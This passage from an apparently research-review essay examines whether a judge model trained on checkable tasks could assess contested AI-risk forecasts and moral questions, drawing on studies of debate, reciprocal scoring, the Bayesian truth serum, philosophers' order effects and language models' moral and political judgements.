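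Some questions could be resolved without showing which side was right. The participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, so the outcome would be very informative about AI's economic effects. But 10 of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

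Each group was most interested in whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics would learn most from a large rise in the superforecasters' estimates.

People may also be poor at predicting what would change their minds. One crux was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. With about ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 37%. With about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without the crux.

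### The choice of comparison cases

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement came from broader differences over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both starting points are accurate, but they suggest very different levels of risk.

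The groups also tended to break the problem up differently. Many sceptics listed things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five of these, each independent and with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The concerned participants were more likely to list things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, also independent and at 50% each, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk is about 97%.

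A judge that is good at mathematics can confirm both calculations. It can also object if either side treats related steps as independent or leaves out some of the ways a step could succeed. But it can't determine from the arithmetic which list describes the world better, and this choice affects the answer far more than any error the judge is likely to find.

### Debate before judges with strong beliefs

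The people arguing may be unusually hard to persuade. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps a judge who only listens and asks questions but has strong beliefs about the subject.

The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, went through three rounds of either debate or consultancy, and then answered again. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the consultant again argued for a randomly assigned side. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

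| Judges' prior views | Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are how much more accurate judges were with debate than with consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them so badly. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they ended up wrong about 60% of the time.

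Debate mostly protected mainstream judges from being talked out of correct answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The judges were still overconfident. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

This is good evidence that debate can help people whose beliefs interfere with their judgment, but the claims weren't contested forecasts. Experts had checked them against scientific journal articles, and Rahman and colleagues used the experts' labels as the correct answers. The public disagreed about COVID-19, but anyone willing to search the literature could settle most of these claims, which makes them costly questions. In a debate about AI and unemployment, the judge would have no such literature to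 check an estimate against. If the debate changed the judge's estimate from 10% to 4%, a tester couldn't tell whether the new estimate was better.

Language models also served as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, and 78.5% when it adopted the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew what these were. These figures don't show that a model could judge a contested forecast, because GPT-4o may have learned the relevant science in training, and the result of an open forecast can't be in any training data.

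### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and report an honest estimate, the best way to match that team's forecast is to do the same.

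The method can also address questions about cause and effect, which outcomes alone can't settle. Suppose we ask forecasters to predict next year's COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. They might predict more deaths with the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Economists could use the same approach to estimate unemployment in 2035 with and without AI.

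The incentives can fail. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. If two of them give the same number, the third does best by matching it, so all three could settle on zero. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer becomes the only stable one if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always do the work, and if they all expect careful work to lead to the same number.

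In one experiment, 1,284 people made forecasts about short-term matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by lottery. On the main measure, the matching group was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

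People agree much more easily on questions like tomorrow's oil price than on contested forecasts. Those who research the oil price tend to find the same evidence and use it in similar ways, so careful answers are usually close. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group both worked carefully, but their estimates differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

The choice of panel can therefore determine the result. Suppose six members of an 11-person panel think a risk is 1% and five think it is 20%. The median is 1%, so anyone rewarded for matching the panel should say 1%. If someone who thinks the risk is 20% replaces one of the six, the best answer becomes 20%, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

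Reciprocal scoring can also reward an error that everybody shares. If a forecaster believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 2%, she scores better by saying 2%. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But in the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-run risk, so a strong record on near-term questions doesn't rule out a shared bias about 2100.

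Their formal model has the same gap. It assumes that each forecaster receives independent information that is correct on average, and that working harder makes this information more precise. If everyone's information comes from the same mistaken theory, the forecasters can all report honestly, agree closely and receive their prizes even if their forecasts are wrong.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to outcome-based scores. A tester could use both by including near-term questions and checking whether the panel does well on them, but that wouldn't reveal an error confined to the long-range questions.

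### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring discourages people from reporting an unusual opinion. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that removes this pressure. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 economists say whether AI will push unemployment above 10%. On average they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

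- yes: ln(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ +0.47
- no: ln(0.60 / 0.75) ≈ −0.22

The economists who said yes score higher even though they are in the minority. A separate part of the score rewards everyone for accurately predicting the share of economists who give each answer.

The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An economist who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes answers than one who believes it is no. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share her view, so her honest answer should earn her the best score. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that, unlike a prediction market, the method doesn't require its organisers ever to learn the truth.

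The method can reward honest answers that are wrong. Suppose a flawed study has persuaded 40 of the 100 economists to say yes, and the other 60 don't realise how widely their colleagues have read it. Yes will be surprisingly common, so the method will reward the economists who believed the study.

The proof that honest answers score best also assumes that people start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. The two economists have seen the same evidence but start from different comparisons. If each thinks the other's starting point is unreasonable, the method no longer guarantees that honest answers score best.

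### What a trained judge could contribute

A judge could find the steps on which a disagreement about a forecast depends and expose mistakes in either side's arguments, which would be useful even if it didn't settle the forecast.

Training on mathematics and code should help most with mistakes. Suppose a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If she would lower her estimate to 6.2% when it does, she has to raise it to 29.7% when it doesn't, because

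0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

If the forecaster says her estimate would be 20% when the crux fails, her answers imply an overall risk of only about 17%. A judge can catch this inconsistency without knowing anything about AI. But Rosenberg and colleagues discarded only 2% of observations as logically incoherent, so correcting such errors would have done little to narrow the disagreement between the groups.

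Finding cruxes is a more promising use, because people seem to be bad at it. Several popular topics were useless to the median participant in both groups, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. A tester could ask a judge to propose new cruxes and measure how much participants expect each one to change their estimates, without waiting for the answers. Finding the step on which a proof depends is a similar task, so practice in mathematics might help. To measure transfer, the tester would compare the judge's cruxes before and after that practice, which none of these studies did. The scores would also depend on participants' predictions of how much their own estimates would change, and those predictions shifted a good deal when participants had more time.

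We have no evidence on whether training on checkable questions makes a judge better at choosing comparison cases. A tester could give the judge old disputes about new technologies and ask which precedents would have been the best guide. But there may be too few of these disputes, and, as with the old medical trials, a language model has probably read how they ended. If the tester instead uses a panel's preferred comparisons as the right answers, a judge trained on the sceptics will learn to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and one trained on the concerned group will learn to start from the extinct mammals.

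## Agreement studies and value questions

The economists who disagree about AI and unemployment agree that the 2035 rate will be a particular number. Of two people who disagree about the animal experiment, one may think it is right or wrong whatever anyone believes, while the other thinks there is nothing to discover beyond people's attitudes to it. So a tester has to say what would make a moral verdict correct before testing whether training on mathematics improves a judge's moral verdicts.

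### Four possible standards

Suppose the judge rules that the experiment is justified. A moral fact may make this ruling true or false, much as 961 is composite whether or not anyone has divided it by 31. If so, transfer is the change in the share of the judge's verdicts that match the moral facts. Nobody knows how to measure this change, because people who believe in moral facts disagree about what they are.

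The ruling could instead be correct if people would endorse it after *ideal reflection*, knowing every relevant fact and thinking for as long as they needed. Nobody has reflected this way, so a tester can only estimate how well the judge's skill transfers. The tester could give a group of people much more time and information than usual and check whether the judge's verdicts moved closer to theirs. The estimate is sound only if a few days of study push people in the same direction as unlimited reflection would.

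Actual majority opinion is much easier to measure. If the judge matches the majority on 70 of 100 moral questions before its mathematics training and on 76 afterwards, transfer is 6 percentage points. But if the majority's answer counts as the right one, the right answer to a moral question about animals can change between countries or decades without anyone learning anything new about animals.

The tester could also accept a range of answers. Either verdict on the experiment might be acceptable, unless it rests on the claim that mice feel nothing. Transfer is then measured by how much the share of verdicts outside the range falls. Someone has to set the range, and the tester learns little from a wide one. For example, if both answers to every yes-or-no question are acceptable, every judge gets full marks.

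The same change in a judge can count as progress by one standard and decline by another. Suppose that after training, the judge stops approving of a cruel custom that most people still accept. It now agrees less with the majority, but it may agree more with what people would think after reflection. This is why one term of the domain-adaptation bound was undefined for moral questions until someone chose a standard.

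### Reflection as the standard

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, leave open whether anything is objectively and universally good, and point out that we can't yet train AI to aim for such goodness. They want AI systems to do what people consider good, but they don't want to rely on people's first answers, for several reasons. People favour their own group. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, as when a malpractice case involves both medicine and law. Some problems take more thought than anyone can give them. The right answer can also depend on the community, as when one expects someone entrusted with money to return at least half of it.

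Their standard is the answer a person would give without these limitations, if they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. Someone who approves of the animal experiment only because she wrongly believes that mice feel little pain would change her answer. Someone who condemns an experiment on dogs but approves of the same one on pigs, and can't name a difference that matters, might also change hers.

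One objection is that there may be no such answer. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that a person isn't a perfectly rational being trapped inside an error-prone mind. If biases are part of how we form values, removing them may leave nothing definite, or the result may depend on which bias is removed first. Irving and Askell accept that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They reply that a method such as debate doesn't need it to be, since a conversation meant to convince a judge makes sense even if the judge relies on intuition and emotion. This shows that people can hold such debates, but not that the winning side is right. Irving and Askell also acknowledge that debate may not work in this setting.

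Another objection is that people may still disagree after reflecting. Irving and Askell expect this, both between individuals and between cultures. They would count an AI system as aligned if it detected that a question depended on such a disagreement and either chose an action that was reasonable either way or returned the question to people. They think doing nothing is a safe fallback on most long-term questions, unlike in emergencies such as brake failure, where a driver must swerve left or right at once.

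Delay is less neutral in the animal experiment case. While the hospital waits, the animals avoid the pain and the patients go without a possible treatment. One side was arguing for that outcome, so a judge that always recommends delay favors that side in practice.

Debate could also make a biased judge worse. If a judge readily accepts arguments that appeal to a prejudice, debaters do best by supplying them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and worsens those of judges below it. They therefore ask whether a person who judges well in one domain also judges well in another. If not, they would have little confidence in debate on questions with no independent source of truth. Knowledge often fails to carry over between subjects, but they think skill in evaluating arguments might. In 2019 they left this to future experiments.

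### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Moral philosophers have more training in logic than most people and have often thought about the same cases for years. If reflection makes moral verdicts more reliable, their verdicts should be more reliable than other people's. Some philosophers have used this idea, called the *expertise defence*, to argue that evidence that ordinary people's intuitions are unreliable does not apply to their own.

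In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order in which people read pairs of moral cases. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

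Each participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker in front of it. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from extremely good to extremely bad.

The share of respondents who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. With only 99 of these specialists, the apparently larger effect may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the effect was smaller among them.

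The wording of the options also affected philosophers' answers. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die.

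Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases as the others did. They were less likely to give the two cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% of the others), but the order of the cases affected their ratings just as much.

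This is weak evidence against ideal reflection as a standard, because a minute or two of thought is far from unlimited time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their result and still suspect that the most expert philosophers wouldn't be swayed. A reader might also reasonably take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make some of the wording effect rational. The evidence on general principles is also mixed. The 2012 study found that the order of the cases influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The 2015 study didn't find this for the main principle it retested, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

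The experiments create a problem for anyone who uses expert verdicts as labels. A tester who shows philosophers Switch first will collect different labels than a tester who shows them Push first. A judge's measured accuracy could then rise or fall even if the judge's verdicts stayed the same.

Discussion between AI systems also changes their moral verdicts, and the direction of the change can depend on the model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), language models rated moral dilemmas alone and after discussion. On dilemmas about failing to act, discussion in pairs moved GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 away from the answer that produces the most total benefit, but moved a Qwen model towards it. If developers used such discussions to approximate reflection, their choice of model would affect the conclusion.

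### How much philosophers disagree

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of philosophers around the world who publish in English. Of the 7,685 contacted, 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some chose more than one.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should you divert a trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
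| Should you push a man off a footbridge to save five? | No 56%, yes 22%, other 22% |
| Is it ordinarily permissible to eat meat? | Yes 48%, no 45%, other 10% |
| Which theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26%, other 12% |

*Consequentialism* judges actions by their results, *deontology* by whether they follow moral rules, and *virtue ethics* by the character they express. About a third of respondents support each. Most respondents believe in moral facts, but the other rows show how little they agree on what those facts are.

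Fewer than one in four of the philosophers contacted finished the survey, so the percentages may not represent the whole profession. Some opinions had also changed since a 2009 survey. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* reports that philosophers who took both moved towards leaving the trolley on its course. They could have moved closer to the truth or followed a fashion. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat the results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

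### Two limits that no training can remove

Disagreement of this kind limits how well any judge can score. Suppose 60% of people think the animal experiment is justified and 40% think it isn't. A judge that says yes will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. One that says no will agree 40% of the time. If it says yes with probability p, the chance of agreement is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

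which is never more than 60%. The same ceiling limits agreement on chat replies and research proposals, but there a tester might hope to raise it by finding more careful annotators. Careful thought may not bring people closer on the animal experiment. On eating meat, even the most popular answer among philosophers would match only about half of them.

A judge can therefore reach the ceiling just by knowing which side is larger, without any moral insight. Reporting the 60:40 split instead of a verdict would be more informative, but it would answer a factual question about people's opinions and leave the hospital's question unanswered.

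The other limit applies when a developer has two standards in mind. Suppose one says to minimise total suffering, the other says never to harm one being for another's benefit, and they give opposite answers to 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. On each of those 30, whatever the judge says is an error by one of the standards. The two error counts therefore add up to at least 30:

errors by the first standard + errors by the second ≥ 30

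If two standards give different answers to 30% of the questions, a judge can divide its errors evenly and get 15% wrong by each standard, or follow one standard perfectly and get 30% wrong by the other. More training can move it between these extremes, but it can't bring both error rates below 15%. The judge can avoid this limit if the tester allows it to say that a question depends on the standard, but it then has to recognise which questions those are.

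### Confidence about mathematics and politics

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this ability. It studies methods for getting true answers out of a language model when nobody can label the task that matters. *Easy-to-hard* methods train on an easier task with known answers, in this case true-or-false statements comparing two numbers. *Unsupervised* methods use no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives confident, opposite scores to a question's "yes" and "no" answers. Another repeatedly shows the model its own earlier guesses as examples.

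The researchers applied these methods to solutions to school mathematics problems mixed with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They had used another language model to edit the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and the political claims scores in between.

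Some methods did well on the mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8. To compare their confidence on the two kinds of claim, Canavan and colleagues calculated

relative confidence = ½V_M / (½V_M + ½V_P + ¼(m_M − m_P)²)

where V_M and V_P are the variances of the mathematics and political scores, and m_M and m_P are their averages. Suppose a method gives every correct solution a score of 2 and every incorrect one −2, in equal numbers, so that V_M is 4. If it gives every political claim 0, relative confidence is 100%. If it gives half of the political claims 2 and the other half −2, relative confidence is 50%, because its scores are just as extreme for politics as for mathematics.

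Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method scored below 60%. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods were about as confident about political claims as about mathematics. Better performance was possible with the same model, because a probe trained on the right answers to the mathematics and a neutral target for the politics separated the two as intended.

However, relative confidence can also be low because the method has only detected that political claims look different from mathematics. If the method in the example gave every political claim a score of 4 for this reason, relative confidence would still be 33%. Canavan and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search separated the examples by source in this way. They acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic and makes this failure more likely. A more realistic mixture might combine factual and moral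 claims about the same animal experiment.

### When politics gets in the way of facts

The same researchers also tested whether the methods could assess factual accuracy when politics was a distraction. They used LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. All the methods mostly tracked political leaning when the question was whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But all except combinations of one type of probe still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy when the question was whether the statement was factually correct.

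Canavan and colleagues suspect that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the model. Two other tests support this. On comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the question was about explicitness. On mathematics, telling the model that a professor favoured one answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Changing the punctuation usually shifted accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

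The mix of training examples could also matter. Two unsupervised methods did much worse at mathematics when all the solutions they learned from were correct, but as well as usual, or better, when all were incorrect. Combining several probes, or easy labels with unsupervised training, sometimes helped but wasn't reliable.

These results don't show how a modern judge would perform. The language models were 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained as assistants and answered without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning, and they note that their list of methods is incomplete. But the failures would be hard to spot in practice. If a judge scores claims about animal pain by which side of the argument they support, a developer with no labels for those claims may never find out.

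### Political leanings after factual training

In an earlier experiment, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts: statements based on Wikipedia, school science, questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and simple facts generated by language models. They trained three models on each set, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

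In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with model size, and it varied by topic. In a regression, the baseline lean was 0.05 reward points to the left. Scores on labour unions leaned a further 0.18 points left, while those on the death penalty shifted 0.20 points right, which reversed the lean. Right-leaning statements also scored higher on taxation.

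Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the factual datasets contained political material. They found such material in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements resembled right-leaning ones in style, for example by using "not" more often. A simple model that uses only short sequences of words showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts, so style may explain the lean on that dataset. The simple model's results did not clearly match the lean on the other three datasets.

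The lean could have come from the models' earlier training text, with the factual examples only bringing it out. The political statements also mix values with facts. One pair sets the claim that clean energy will create jobs against the claim that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model might score the first higher for its apparent accuracy rather than its left-wing values. This explanation doesn't work as well for pairs mostly about values, such as whether abortion should be legal.

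Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left, so the effect isn't specific to factual training. The results show that training on apparently neutral questions doesn't guarantee neutral scores on political ones, but we can't tell from them whether the factual training made the models better or worse judges of values.

### Reasoning models and moral dilemmas

Training a model to reason could affect its moral judgements more directly. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that favours whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. The researchers asked whether better logical reasoning makes models more open to utilitarian reasoning.

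Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four models and several wordings. The table shows how often each model's answer was to sacrifice one person to save five, both when the prompt only named the dilemma and when the prompt described it in full.

| Model | Reasons first | Trolley, named | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
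|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | Yes | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

In the trolley case, GPT-4o looked less utilitarian only because it often refused to answer or avoided the question when the prompt was short. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models were more utilitarian when they had a full description. GPT-4o-mini gave the utilitarian answer 92% of the time when the question changed from whether the user should push the man to whether pushing him was morally permissible, a sharp increase. With the same prompt and model version, GPT-4o answered yes 30% of the time on one day and 14% nine days later. Answers to one prompt on one day are therefore weak evidence about a model's moral views.

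In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models gave in 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car with their scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. More capable models relied more on consequences when one group was larger than the other, and more on moral rules when the groups were the same size. Across all the problems, MMLU scores didn't correlate significantly with the type of reasoning. A more capable model hasn't necessarily had more training in reasoning, so this is at best indirect evidence about the effect of such training.

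The models' reasons also relied more on moral rules when given before the decision, and more on consequences when given after it. A judge's written explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how it reached its verdict.

Habits of mathematical reasoning may sometimes hinder reasoning about values. *CLASH* (2025) compared successful and unsuccessful reasoning about dilemmas between conflicting values. The successful reasoning used less verification and less working backwards from a goal, two habits previously studied in mathematical reasoning. This is only a correlation, and "successful" means that the answer matched the benchmark's labels.

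None of these studies trained a model on mathematics and compared its moral verdicts before and after. Even if one did and the model became more utilitarian, only someone who already thought utilitarian answers were better would count the change as an improvement.

### Training a model to argue well

It might work better to reward good moral arguments directly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that a person in each one could fulfil either duty but not both. The program could not check which duty mattered more.

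For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory. It then judged every pair itself, in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments that won. The table shows the model's results on moral tests it hadn't trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
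| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it was no less influenced by the person asking and slightly worse at fables. It also learned a style in which words such as "must" and "should" were much more common, and these words were among the features the judge rewarded most. A tester who checked only for consistency would have concluded that the model's moral judgement had improved.

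Practice at making moral arguments didn't make the model a better judge of arguments. Its judgments became less consistent. On arguments written by people, it reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs when the two arguments were swapped, up from 29.9% before training. On pairs where its verdict was stable both before and after training, its agreement with human ratings stayed at about 82%.

The study tested one small model, with a single training run for each version of the method. The standards behind the tests are also debatable, since each fable has one official moral and a user's framing is sometimes right. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the same pattern when they used invented dilemmas and when they let training affect the model's private reasoning.

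### Applying a standard and choosing one

A hospital ethics committee that consults a judge about the animal experiment needs help with several tasks, and practice on checkable questions could prepare the judge for some of them.

The judge can check *factual premises*. If the researchers say that no other method would answer their question, the judge can look for one. If they say that 40 mice are enough, the judge can redo the statistics. These are ordinary questions that take a lot of work to check, and skill in mathematics and code directly helps with the second. The LIAR results suggest, though, that a judge may confuse whether a premise is accurate with which side it supports.

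A tester can also check whether a judge is consistent, without knowing the right verdict, by swapping the order of two cases or changing a detail that shouldn't matter. If the committee approves an experiment but last year rejected a less painful one with the same expected benefit, it should be able to explain what has changed. Irving and Askell cite a study that sent employers about 5,000 CVs and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The names affected how many employers replied. We may not know whom an employer should have hired, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have affected the decision. A good judge must pass such tests, but passing them is far from enough, because a judge that approves every experiment would also be consistent.

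Practice in mathematics is less likely to help a judge notice when relevant considerations are missing. A tester could remove an important point from a committee's report on an animal experiment, such as what happens to the animals afterwards, and see whether the judge asks about it. People who disagree about the experiment could still agree that the report should include that point.

Once the committee has chosen a standard, how to apply it can become a nearly checkable question. *CORDA* (2026) tests this by giving language models an explicit order of moral priorities. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when the priorities were simple prohibitions, such as avoiding direct personal harm, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when they had to compare the proportions of people harmed by different actions. Mathematics training might well improve the second result, and a tester could check by running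 the benchmark on the same model before and after training.

Choosing the standard is a different task, and a judge doesn't practice it by working on mathematics problems. Without instructions, nearly all the models in *CORDA* ranked avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm, and some still did so when told to use a different order. A committee that doesn't specify a standard will therefore get a verdict based on the judge's default. If the judge counts the animals' pain as direct harm, it may reject the experiment no matter how many patients the results could help, and the committee may mistake this default for a conclusion about the evidence.
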